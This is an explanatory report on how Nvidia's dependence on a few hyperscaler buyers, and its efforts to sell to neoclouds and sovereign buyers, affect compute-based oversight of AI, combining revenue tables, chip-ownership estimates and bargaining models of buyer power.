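# How Nvidia's search for more customers affects the oversight of AI through computing power

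## Nvidia, its large customers and the idea of a compute chokepoint

Nvidia is an American company that designs most of the world's accelerators, the chips built for the parallel arithmetic that AI systems need. Its largest customers are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud data centers on the largest scale. They include Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and most counts add Oracle and Meta, which runs data centers of similar size for its own use. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* also lists Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Microsoft as competitors, because they design their own accelerators.

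Nvidia's position suggests that a dominant chip vendor dependent on a few buyers will look for others, and that as it finds them, chips will pass to more owners than governments can easily watch. A wider spread of owners matters because much thinking about AI policy relies on compute-based oversight, meaning rules and checks that work by counting, locating, licensing or refusing computing power ("compute" for short).

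The first part is already treated almost as common knowledge. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who holds it, wrote in 2026 that Nvidia supports and invests in neoclouds to stop a few powerful buyers from dominating the market. Neoclouds are newer and smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that mainly rent out accelerators. *Chasing the AI cloud in Europe*, a study from the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, attributes the same motive to Nvidia and reports that about 78 percent of the alternative AI cloud companies in its sample had a strategic partnership with Nvidia in November 2025. Neither source offers much evidence of the motive. Epoch's remark is a footnote to a method for counting chips, and a company that simply wanted more sales would also sign many partnerships.

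### One accelerator from design to use

Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies manufacture them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-center GPUs, the type of accelerator it sells, at over 90 percent. That figure excludes other types of accelerator, most importantly Google's TPUs. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds around 25 percent of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share is TPUs. Nearly a fifth of the total is therefore Google TPUs rather than Nvidia chips. Until recently Google rented out its TPUs but did not sell them. Epoch AI reports that the AI developer Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth in late 2025 and early 2026.

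Manufacturing is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It needs machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nvidia also uses Samsung as a foundry and buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung.

Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (also known as Foxconn) and Wistron then assemble and test the product. Many accelerators next go to a direct customer, a company that buys from Nvidia itself. This is often a server maker, such as Dell or Supermicro, that builds the chips into servers and sells them on. In fiscal 2026 one direct customer brought in 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue and another 14 percent. A cloud company that gets its chips through a server maker is an indirect customer. Nvidia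 estimates its revenue from indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, so from the first resale onward it is partly inferring where its chips end up.

The servers go to an operator, the company that runs the data center where the chips sit. Nobody publishes a full list of operators, and the best figures are for owners, which are usually but not always the same companies. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, Oracle is reportedly buying all the compute, while Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own around 60 percent of all Nvidia compute. The AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, owns at least 3 percent, and CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner. Roughly a quarter remains for everyone else, including dozens of neoclouds and the sovereign buyers, which are governments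 or companies acting for a national AI project. CoreWeave, itself a neocloud, has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next fifteen neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined.

Many of the best-known AI developers rent their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips (the usual unit of comparison) and Anthropic about 1.2 million, though both figures could be off by about a third. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* traces most of OpenAI's supply to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and most of Anthropic's to Amazon and Google. Microsoft also rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers. *Chasing the AI cloud in Europe*, drawing on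 the writer Ed Zitron, attributes 62 to 77 percent of CoreWeave's revenue to Microsoft contracts and to compute for OpenAI. A chip's owner can therefore change without changing which company decides what runs on it.

The people who use the resulting products come last. OpenAI alone has around a billion users. Oversight through hardware has little effect at this stage because each person uses very little compute.

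### Two chokepoints

A compute chokepoint is a stage in the supply or use of AI chips that involves so few companies that controlling them controls access to the chips. The path just described has an upstream chokepoint in design and manufacture, with Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and a downstream one among the few operators that hold most of the chips. They are easy to conflate, and Sastry and colleagues list cloud services with lithography and chip design as links in a single concentrated supply chain.

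Upstream and downstream control give a government different powers. Upstream, it decides who may receive a chip, mainly at the time of sale. Downstream control lasts as long as the chip is in service, because the operator can see who is renting it and can cut the renter off. Epoch AI notes that as of early 2026, export rules barred Chinese companies from importing leading American chips, but the companies could lawfully rent the same chips in data centers outside China.

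Selling to more customers directly affects only the downstream chokepoint. Suppose Nvidia sells a neocloud ten thousand accelerators that would otherwise have gone to Microsoft. The chips still come from the same designer and the same foundry, so a government with authority over those companies has as much control over the supply as before, but it must now ask the neocloud, rather than Microsoft, about the chips after they are sold. Any effect on the upstream chokepoint is indirect and could even strengthen it. If hyperscalers moved most of their work to their own chips, design would spread among more companies, so a broader customer base for Nvidia may help keep design concentrated.

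The evidence so far does not show the downstream chokepoint disappearing. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, even though Nvidia was courting other buyers throughout that period. However, the count includes Google's and Amazon's own chips, which Nvidia's choice of customers does not affect. The amount of compute outside the five also grew while its share fell from 37 to 29 percent. This required the world total to rise by more than about 28 percent, and it rose by far more than that. Nvidia alone shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. For an overseer who has to keep track of actual chips, the amount probably matters more than the share.

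### Why compute looked governable

The idea of using these chokepoints to govern AI has several sources, and Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang with an early version in 2018. Their own paper, published in February 2024 by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and elsewhere, is the best-known version. It compares the inputs that AI development needs: data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and skill is hard to measure, but a chip is a physical object that only one party can use at a given moment. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has a combination of four properties that the other inputs lack.

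Compute is detectable because training a large model takes a great deal of it in one place. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling, and by one estimate only around 140 data centers of the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. However, a satellite image of a building does not reveal what its computers are doing, and an owner might hide a data center underground.

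Computing power is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. No one can restrict an algorithm this way once it is public, and the American government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. The number of chip holders matters because a government can exclude users only through them.

Compute is also *quantifiable*. An inspector can count chips and multiply by their speed, and governments can set legal thresholds in the same units. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and any cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster at the cluster threshold, running at full theoretical speed, would need 10<sup>26</sup>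 / 10<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the training-run threshold.

The last property is the *concentrated supply chain*, which the paper treats as a support for the other three. Nvidia's search for customers affects this part of the argument. A large data center draws as much power whoever owns it, and a chip is as easy to count in Jakarta as in Virginia. But with more owners, more companies must report, answer questions and refuse service before a regulator can make use of those physical facts.

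Sastry and colleagues expected these properties to help governments see who is developing advanced AI, steer computing power toward some uses and users, and enforce rules. But they cautioned that the amount of compute is only a rough proxy for danger, because better algorithms let developers do more with less of it and some narrow but dangerous systems need little. They also warned that controls create incentives for diversion, the passing of chips to users or countries that export rules do not allow. They saw drawbacks to concentration as well. They reported objections from Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard to proposals for licensing large-scale compute, including that licenses could shut out competitors and centralize power, and they discussed redistributing compute across and within countries as one possible policy. If compute should be spread more widely, some of Nvidia's sales to new buyers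 could count as a benefit, even if they make oversight harder.

Six weeks later, three of the same researchers repeated the core of the case in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield 2024), with the emphasis on feasibility. Later evidence on smuggling is less encouraging. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia compute reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of American rules. Its median estimate for all official Nvidia sales to Chinese customers since 2022 is 400,000. Most of the smuggled chips appear to have passed through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. This is only weak support for the worry about chips having more owners, because Epoch assumes from the start that no chips sold to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI were smuggled.

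### The tools and the chain of claims

Four tools make up most of compute-based oversight. Under export licensing, a seller needs a government's permission to ship chips above set performance thresholds to certain countries, or to companies with headquarters there. Customer checks require a cloud company to identify who is renting its accelerators, as a bank must identify its account holders. Under reporting rules for large training runs, a developer or cloud company notifies a regulator when training a model takes more than a set amount of computation. Location checks use technical means or inspections to test whether a chip is where its owner says it is.

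Licensing acts at the upstream chokepoint, while customer checks depend on operators downstream, as does reporting wherever developers rent their chips. For Nvidia's search for buyers to weaken this system, each of the following has to be true:

1. A few hyperscalers buy so much of Nvidia's output, and can replace so much of it with chips of their own, that Nvidia depends on them.
2. That dependence gives the hyperscalers buyer power, the ability to obtain better terms than they would get in a market with many buyers.
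3. Nvidia builds up other buyers in order to reduce the dependence, and would do less of it if growth were its only aim.
4. Its investments in neoclouds, its sales to sovereign buyers and its campaign for looser export rules change where accelerators go.
5. Operators outside the hyperscalers consequently hold more accelerators, in more places, than they otherwise would.
6. Some or all of the four tools work less well when more operators hold the chips.
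7. Neither tighter control upstream nor checks by Nvidia on its own customers make up for the loss.

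## How concentrated Nvidia's sales are

Until January 2026, Nvidia reported its data center sales as a single figure, so investors had to rely on executives' remarks to learn how much came from the largest cloud companies. Nvidia began splitting the figure in the quarter that ended in April 2026 (Our World in Data, 2026). It now reports revenue for Hyperscale and for ACIE (AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise), which covers all its other data center customers. In August, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, described these other customers as sovereign buyers, regional neoclouds, and businesses that run their own sites, including data centers cut off from outside networks (Fortune, 2026).

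Nvidia also recast older quarters using the new categories. The table gives Nvidia's recast figures up to July 2026 and secwatch.observer's figures for the quarter to October. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2027 covers most of calendar 2026.

| Quarter ending | Fiscal quarter | Data center ($bn) | Hyperscale ($bn) | ACIE ($bn) | ACIE share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Q1 2025 | 22.6 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 52% |
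| July 2024 | Q2 2025 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 12.9 | 49% |
| October 2024 | Q3 2025 | 30.8 | 15.6 | 15.1 | 49% |
| January 2025 | Q4 2025 | 35.6 | 19.9 | 15.6 | 44% |
| April 2025 | Q1 2026 | 39.1 | 22.3 | 16.9 | 43% |
| July 2025 | Q2 2026 | 41.1 | 24.2 | 16.9 | 41% |
| October 2025 | Q3 2026 | 51.2 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 31% |
| January 2026 | Q4 2026 | 62.3 | 42.2 | 20.1 | 32% |
| April 2026 | Q1 2027 | 75.2 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 43% |
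| July 2026 | Q2 2027 | 89.0 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 45% |
| October 2026 | Q3 2027 | 107.6 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 44% |

Over the first year and a half, Nvidia became more dependent on hyperscalers, whose purchases more than tripled while ACIE sales grew by 38 percent. Much of the shift came in the quarter to October 2025, when hyperscale revenue rose by $11 billion and ACIE revenue fell slightly. ACIE's share recovered just as abruptly in the quarter to April 2026, when its revenue rose by $12 billion and hyperscale revenue by less than $1 billion.

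The latest ACIE share, 44 percent, is the same as in January 2025. Sales outside the hyperscalers have grown greatly in dollars, partly with Nvidia's own financial support, but their share of revenue has only recovered what it lost during 2025. Since April 2024, hyperscale revenue has grown about 5.5 times and ACIE revenue about four times. Nvidia's sales have therefore diversified rapidly since October 2025 but are more concentrated among the hyperscalers than in early 2024.

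Kress told investors in August 2026 that customers outside the hyperscalers would make up roughly half of the data center business. Their share fell by a point in the next quarter. In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, the investor Tunguz (2026) links the drop to Nvidia's tighter terms for financing neoclouds. He may prove right in time, but the remarks he quotes date from November, after the quarter had closed, and one point is small compared with the other changes in the table.

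### The company that changed category

Nvidia decides which customers count as hyperscale. It first presented the quarter to April 2026 as an almost even split between Hyperscale and ACIE. In its filing for the quarter to July, Nvidia (2026) moved one company from ACIE to Hyperscale because that company's business model had changed, and it adjusted the earlier quarters to match. This changed the April split to 57 percent Hyperscale and 43 percent ACIE.

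Nvidia did not name the company, but its size can be roughly estimated from the revenue figures. An even split of $75.2 billion would put $37.6 billion in each category. Hyperscale now stands at $43.1 billion for that quarter, so the company must have bought roughly $5 billion worth of products in three months. Few buyers outside the five usual hyperscalers operate on that scale. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had told investors to expect total capital spending of $6 billion to $7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If the company that moved is a neocloud, the hyperscale category now includes one of the buyers people mean when they talk about Nvidia diversifying.

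The change also made the July results look odd. S&P Global (2026) reported that hyperscale revenue beat analysts' expectations by 11.7 percent while ACIE revenue missed them by 4.1 percent. This means analysts had expected about $43.6 billion and $42.0 billion respectively. That split is close to even, so they were probably still using the old categories. If the company spent another $5 billion with Nvidia that quarter, ACIE revenue under the old categories would have exceeded $45 billion and beaten the forecast.

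The figures for the quarter to January 2026 are harder to reconcile. At the time, Kress said that the top five cloud providers and hyperscalers accounted for a little over 50 percent of data center revenue. Epoch AI assumes these are the usual five hyperscalers and puts their share at 53 percent, or about $33 billion. The recast hyperscale figure for the same quarter is $42.2 billion, or 68 percent. One more company buying around $5 billion a quarter would explain only about half of the $9 billion difference. Either the hyperscale category includes several companies beyond the five, or Nvidia now traces more of its indirect sales to the five.

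Nvidia said in the same quarter that growth "was led by the rest of our Data Center customers as revenue diversified". On the recast figures, ACIE revenue did grow faster than hyperscale revenue, by 25 percent against 20 percent, but hyperscale supplied $7.1 billion of the $11.1 billion increase.

The older remarks are hard to compare even with one another because they covered different sets of companies. In 2024 and most of 2025, Nvidia usually gave a share for large cloud providers, which Epoch AI takes to exclude Meta. In January 2026 it gave a share for hyperscalers, including Meta. Both shares were about 50 percent. The recast series is better evidence for the trend because Nvidia used the same categories throughout, though outsiders do not know exactly which companies are in each.

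### Direct customers

Nvidia's filings contain a second measure of concentration, which gives a different picture. American accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that brings in 10 percent or more of its revenue, and Nvidia does this for its direct customers. In the quarter to July 2025, two of them brought in 23 and 16 percent of revenue. A year later only one customer was above the threshold, at 16 percent, which looks like a steep fall in concentration.

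In the half-year figures, however, the combined revenue share of the disclosed direct customers rose from 35 percent in the first half of fiscal 2026 to 44 percent in the first half of fiscal 2027. Two customers brought in 20 and 15 percent of revenue in the earlier period, and three brought in 16, 15 and 13 percent in the later one.

Both sets of figures can be true only if customers' purchases shifted sharply between the first two quarters of fiscal 2027. A customer that accounted for 13 percent of revenue over the half-year bought about $23 billion of products. If it accounted for less than 10 percent of revenue in the second quarter, it bought less than $9.6 billion then and more than $13 billion in the first quarter, or about a sixth of Nvidia's $81.6 billion revenue that quarter. By the same arithmetic, purchases by at least one of the two larger customers fell even more.

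Yet the split between hyperscale and ACIE barely changed over those three months, with the ACIE share going from 43 to 45 percent. The end buyers were buying in much the same proportions, even though the mix of companies ordering directly from Nvidia had changed a good deal. Nvidia's revenue by region, which is based on where each direct customer has its headquarters, suggests how that mix changed. Taiwan's share rose from 15 percent in the first quarter to 28 percent in the second, and revenue from American direct customers fell by $3.7 billion even as the total rose by $14.6 billion. The most likely explanation is that more orders went through the many manufacturers in Taiwan that assemble servers for companies elsewhere.

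Direct-customer shares are a poor guide to who uses Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's list of direct customers includes server makers, distributors, cloud companies, AI developers and firms that assemble complete systems. Cloud companies and AI developers are also on its list of indirect customers, because some buy by both routes. Neoclouds are only on the indirect list, as "Neocloud builders" in the fiscal 2026 annual report and "AI clouds" in the July 2026 filing. A sale to a neocloud such as CoreWeave or Nebius will therefore normally count toward the share of whichever server maker handled the order.

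If Microsoft and twenty neoclouds all bought through one server maker, Nvidia would report a single very large customer. If Microsoft instead spread its orders over five server makers, none of them might reach 10 percent, and Nvidia's largest end customer would disappear from this part of the filing. Direct-customer shares help estimate how much Nvidia would lose if one manufacturer failed or did not pay. The split by end customer is more relevant to buyer power and oversight, even though Nvidia estimates part of it.

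Nvidia's corresponding filing for the quarter to October 2026 is late. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia notified the American securities regulator on December 4 that it had missed the deadline after finding "material weaknesses" in its internal controls over financial reporting, and that it planned to file within the five-day extension. Nvidia said the weaknesses involved senior managers who failed to report relationships and to set the right tone. The board is also investigating possible breaches of export rules. Neither the weaknesses nor the investigation amounts to a finding that Nvidia sorted its customers wrongly, but the company does the sorting internally and nobody outside can repeat it.

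### Whose demand ACIE represents

Even an accurate ACIE figure would overstate how much of Nvidia's business is independent of the hyperscalers. When a neocloud buys accelerators to fill a rental contract with Microsoft, Nvidia records an ACIE sale, although the neocloud would not have bought them without that contract.

CoreWeave is the most important case because of its size. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung estimates that at least 62 percent of its revenue comes from Microsoft contracts and compute for OpenAI, a far larger share than any two end customers account for at Nvidia. The estimate comes secondhand from a critic of the industry, and it combines a hyperscaler with an AI developer, so it doesn't isolate the hyperscalers' share of CoreWeave's capacity. Other neoclouds may also have a different mix of customers. One that serves local businesses in Norway or India, for example, may have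 no hyperscaler customers.

There is no public figure for the share of all ACIE purchases that hyperscalers rent. In the quarter to October 2026, each 10 percent of ACIE purchases that served hyperscalers would raise their effective share of Nvidia's data center sales by 4.4 percentage points. If they rented a quarter of ACIE purchases, their share would be about 67 percent instead of 56, close to the level of late 2025. Nvidia itself supports some of the remaining demand, since it has promised certain neoclouds that it will rent capacity they cannot rent out to others.

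Hyperscalers also buy some of their chips to serve other companies. OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought Nvidia chips equal to just over 500,000 H100s in the first three quarters of 2025, and that by September the Abilene campus, which Oracle equips for OpenAI, had about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Around half of Oracle's purchases therefore went to OpenAI. Oracle, Microsoft and CoreWeave all supply OpenAI with computing power, but Nvidia's sales to the first two count as hyperscale revenue and its sales to CoreWeave count as ACIE revenue. If OpenAI moved a contract from Oracle to CoreWeave, Nvidia's customer base would look more diverse even though the same company would be using the chips.

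### Who owns the chips

Nvidia does not publish its sales to each end customer. Epoch AI has made the most detailed public attempt to estimate them. It first estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold, based mainly on revenue and average prices, and then divides them among owners. For the hyperscalers, it combines Nvidia's remarks about their joint share with estimates for individual companies from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia.

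Most of those estimates date from 2024 or early 2025, so Epoch AI checks them against the companies' capital spending. Bloomberg and Omdia together put Meta at about 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue. If that figure had stayed the same in 2025, the share of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when Meta was building AI data centers as fast as it could. Epoch AI therefore raised the estimate for Meta to about 13 percent. Its other estimates for 2025 are 21 percent for Microsoft, about 9 percent each for Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8 percent for Oracle.

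A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because hyperscalers seem to pay less per chip. If their share of the market is *h* and their discount is *d*, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

(1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*).

With *h* at about one half and *d* between 5 and 10 percent, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06, and Epoch AI scales up the hyperscalers' chip counts by this factor. The correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the shares. Oracle's share is based on one outside estimate for 2024 and on inference from its spending. Epoch AI treats Amazon and Google alike because it cannot tell whether one of them has cut back on Nvidia as its own chips improved.

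The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. For the five hyperscalers, these shares give 21² + 13² + 9² + 9² + 7.5², or about 830, and smaller buyers would add little. American antitrust agencies generally regard a market as moderately concentrated from 1,000 and highly concentrated above 1,800. Nvidia has roughly 90 percent of the market for data-center GPUs, which by itself gives the sellers' side a score of over 8,000. Nvidia's buyers are therefore much less concentrated than the sellers, and only Microsoft accounts for as much as a fifth of its data center sales. However, the index doesn't account for each buyer's alternatives to buying from Nvidia, and several of these buyers design their own chips.

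The evidence on CoreWeave is better, because the company has published its GPU count for some years and its power capacity for others. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU including the rest of the server and supporting equipment. Epoch AI used similar ratios, adjusted for newer chips, to estimate how many GPUs the 490 megawatts added in 2025 could power. It estimated that CoreWeave had about 497,000 GPUs in operation at the end of 2025, equivalent to 781,000 H100s (with a 90 percent range of 758,000 to 805,000). At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

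CoreWeave is still small beside the hyperscalers. Its fleet accounts for between 4 and 5 percent of all the Nvidia compute sold since 2022, while theirs account for about 60 percent. Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown of the compute that belongs to smaller owners, and says only that neoclouds may hold most of it. Sovereign projects overlap heavily with those neoclouds, because national governments often promote projects that local cloud companies own. The estimate is therefore least certain about the smaller owners, whose holdings matter most for judging how widely Nvidia's chips have spread.

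Ownership also changes much more slowly than sales. In the first three quarters of fiscal 2027, hyperscalers accounted for 56 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, down from 64 percent in fiscal 2026. If chips sold in 2026 doubled the stock that existed at the end of 2025, and 56 percent of them went to hyperscalers, the hyperscalers' share of all Nvidia compute would fall only from 60 to 58 percent. This calculation is approximate because Nvidia's hyperscale category is probably wider than Epoch AI's five companies. So far, only the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's new sales has clearly fallen, and only since late 2025.

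Neither measure covers the companies that decide what runs on the chips. OpenAI, for example, rented nearly all of the computing power it was using at the end of 2025. That computing power would be roughly 9 percent of all the Nvidia compute sold since 2022, or about twice CoreWeave's entire fleet.

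## How dependence on a few large buyers weakens a supplier

The sales figures show that Nvidia depends on a handful of hyperscalers, but large customers don't always get good terms. Whether they get a lower price depends on what each side could do without the other, and the hyperscalers would also have trouble replacing Nvidia. Since the 1950s, economists have studied how buyers' size affects the prices they pay, mostly in markets such as groceries, medicines and cable television.

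### Why monopsony is the wrong model

A monopsony is a market with a single buyer, which can lower the price by buying less. This only works if sellers need a higher price per unit to supply more, for example because additional units cost more to make.

Suppose sellers will supply *q* chips at a price of 10 + *q*, and every chip is worth 50 to whoever buys it. Many competing buyers would bid the price up to 50 and take 40 chips. A single buyer raises the price of every chip by buying one more. Its total bill is *q*(10 + *q*), so one more chip adds about 10 + 2*q*, and it stops buying when that added cost reaches 50. It therefore buys 20 chips at 30 each, getting the lower price by buying half as many chips as the competing buyers would.

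The market for accelerators differs from the textbook model on both the buying and selling sides. Microsoft, the largest of the hyperscalers, accounts for only about a fifth of Nvidia's data center sales. If it held back orders to bring the price down, Amazon, Google and Meta would pay the lower price too. The economist Roman Inderst notes in an OECD talk, *The Economics of Buyer Power*, that withholding demand also benefits other buyers, who may be the buyer's own rivals. On the selling side, the model assumes suppliers who accept the market price, as small farmers might when only one mill is in reach. Nvidia, which dominates its market, is not such a supplier. The hyperscalers also show no obvious sign of holding back, since their purchases from Nvidia have grown so quickly, though in principle they might have bought even more.

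When a market has few sellers and few buyers, which is called bilateral concentration, economists usually treat it as a bargaining problem. Inderst prefers the bargaining model where each side has relatively few firms, products differ, firms negotiate in pairs, and contracts may vary substantially between customers. The accelerator market seems to fit this description. Its contracts are confidential, but Epoch AI assumes that hyperscalers get a discount, which would be hard to explain if everyone bought at one market price. Inderst knows of no model flexible enough to cover both monopsony and bargaining, so an analyst usually has to choose between them.

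The effect of buyer power on the number of chips sold depends on whether the buyer acts as a monopsonist or bargains with the supplier. A monopsonist buys fewer chips than it would at a competitive price. A buyer and supplier who bargain both benefit from trading every chip that is worth more to the buyer than to anyone else, and they dispute how to divide the gain. *Market Power in Bilateral Monopoly* observes that firms that agree on the quantity may still disagree on the wholesale price, because the price distributes the profit between them. Strong buyers could therefore cost Nvidia a great deal of money without changing how many accelerators exist or who owns them.

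### How the fallbacks set the price

A simple model shows how other buyers can help a supplier. Take one chip and one hyperscaler, and let

- *v* be the chip's value to the hyperscaler,
- *b* be the hyperscaler's gain per chip from its own alternative, such as a chip it designs itself,
- *r* be what the supplier earns by selling the chip elsewhere.

At a price *p* the hyperscaler gains *v* − *p*, and without a deal it would gain *b*. The supplier earns *p*, and without a deal it would earn *r*. The deal therefore makes the hyperscaler better off by *v* − *p* − *b* and the supplier by *p* − *r*. Together they gain *v* − *b* − *r*. If they split this gain equally, then

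*v* − *p* − *b* = *p* − *r*, which gives *p* = (*v* − *b* + *r*) / 2.

The cost of making the chip doesn't matter here because the supplier pays it whoever the customer is. If the supplier could cancel production instead, *r* would never fall below the cost saved by cancelling.

Suppose *v* = 50, *b* = 20 and *r* = 10. The joint gain is 20, each side gets 10 of it, and the price is 20. If new buyers would pay 26, *r* rises to 26, the joint gain shrinks to 4 and the price rises to 28. The hyperscaler still buys every chip, because its gain of 22 is better than the 20 it could get from its alternative. The supplier earns 8 more per chip, even though it sells none to the new buyers. On an order of 60 chips, having those buyers available is worth 480 to the supplier, so it should be willing to spend up to 480 to attract them.

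If the hyperscaler's own chip then improves until *b* = 30, the hyperscaler will pay at most 50 − 30 = 20. The other buyers offer 26, so they get the chips.

| Hyperscaler's alternative (*b*) | Supplier's alternative (*r*) | Joint gain from a deal | Price per chip | Who gets the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 | Hyperscaler |
| 20 | 26 | 4 | 28 | Hyperscaler |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 15 | Hyperscaler |
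| 30 | 26 | none | 26 | Other buyers |

Having other buyers is worth more to the supplier in the lower half of the table. When *b* is 30, a supplier whose best alternative is to sell at 10 gets a price of 15. If it could sell to other buyers at 26, it would earn 11 more per chip, or 660 more on the whole order. A supplier that expects its customers' own chips to improve therefore has a reason to build up other buyers beforehand.

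Only the last row would show up in a count of who owns accelerators, because in the second row the search for other buyers succeeds completely without changing ownership. A real supplier probably can't keep the two cases separate. An offer of 26 is a threat only if the company behind it has a building, electricity and paying customers, and it won't keep those for long if it never receives any chips. The supplier therefore has to sell some chips to the alternative buyers to keep them available, and those sales change who owns accelerators.

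The formula may also exaggerate what the other buyers are worth. It suits fallbacks that each side can use during the dispute, where any improvement changes the price. Other fallbacks are available only to a party that ends the talks for good. *Countervailing Power and Dynamic Efficiency* (Inderst and Wey, 2010) applies the "outside option principle" from bargaining theory to these. The two sides divide the whole value as though neither had an alternative, and a fallback affects the result only if it is better than that party's share. On this principle, a chip that is worth 50 and already made sells for 25. The hyperscaler's fallback of 20 and the supplier's chance to sell elsewhere for 10 don't affect the price, because neither side can credibly threaten to give up 25 for less. If the outside offer rises to 26, so does the price. The other buyers have then added 1 per chip, or 60 on the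 order, where the formula gives 480.

How much a large buyer can weaken Nvidia's bargaining position depends on what each side can fall back on in a dispute. Daniel O'Brien, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, separates a large buyer's threat to make an input itself from the profits each side earns during a disagreement. A hyperscaler that already runs its own accelerators would keep running them during a dispute with Nvidia, so its fallback is mostly the profit it would still earn. A hyperscaler that would first have to design a chip can threaten to do so, but that option may be too poor to affect the negotiation. Nvidia's unsold chips help it during the dispute if another customer would take them at once, but not if a new data center must first be built for them.

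### What a buyer's size could change

In 1952, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that large buyers had an advantage in extracting price concessions. He called this countervailing power because he expected it to offset the market power of large suppliers (Ellison and Snyder, *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals*, 2010). Later economists have tried to work out where the advantage would come from. For size to lower the price in the formula, it has to raise *b*, lower *r*, or give the buyer more than half of the joint gain. Inderst and Wey know of no formal argument for the last of these, so they hold the split at one half and look at the fallbacks.

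Michael Katz's 1987 theory is about *b* when buyers threaten to make the input themselves. Making it requires a fixed outlay, which a large buyer can spread over more units. Suppose a buyer would gain 30 per chip from using its own design, before design costs, and the design costs 600. For a company that needs 60 chips, the design adds 10 to the cost of each, so *b* is 20. For one that needs 20 chips, it adds 30, so *b* is zero. If *r* is 10, the large company pays 20 for the supplier's chip and the small one pays 30. A buyer can get the discount without carrying out its threat, as long as the supplier believes it would.

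Several hyperscalers have designed their own accelerators rather than just threatening to. In the example, a buyer that has already spent 600 on a design can ignore that cost in later decisions, which raises *b* from 20 to 30 and cuts the price from 20 to 15. The advantage is partly temporary because designs become outdated. If the next generation costs another 600, the buyer has to decide again whether to pay it.

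*Buyer Power and Supplier Incentives* (Inderst and Wey, 2007) centers on the other fallback, the supplier's. It finds that large buyers can reduce the value of that fallback when the supplier has limited capacity or costs that rise steeply with output. A supplier that loses a small order can easily sell the chips to other customers, but one that loses a large order has to sell many chips at once, and the last of them may sell for little. Suppose other customers would take 20 more chips at 26, another 20 at 18 and another 20 at 10. The supplier's fallback is then 26 per chip for an order of 20, but averages 18 for an order of 60. If both buyers have an alternative worth 20, the small one pays 28 and the large one pays 24.

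This theory best matches the usual account of Nvidia's position. It implies that a supplier needs enough other customers to absorb a large buyer's whole order without a steep fall in price. One extra customer that wants 20 chips at 26 does little for a supplier that stands to lose an order of 60. Inderst and Wey add that large buyers can induce suppliers to adopt strategies that increase output, so the response to buyer power may put more of the product on the market as well as shift it between customers.

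However, a large buyer may find it equally hard to replace a large supplier. Suppose the company that wants 60 chips can find good substitutes for only some of them, so that its alternative averages 12 instead of 20. The price is then (50 − 12 + 18) / 2 = 28, the same as the small buyer pays. Inderst and Montez, in *Buyer power and mutual dependency in a model of negotiations*, reach a more general version of this result for several buyers and several sellers with rising costs. In their model, a larger buyer pays a lower unit price if buyers' bargaining power is high enough, and a higher one if it is low. They conclude that size makes the two sides depend on each other, which helps the buyer only in some circumstances.

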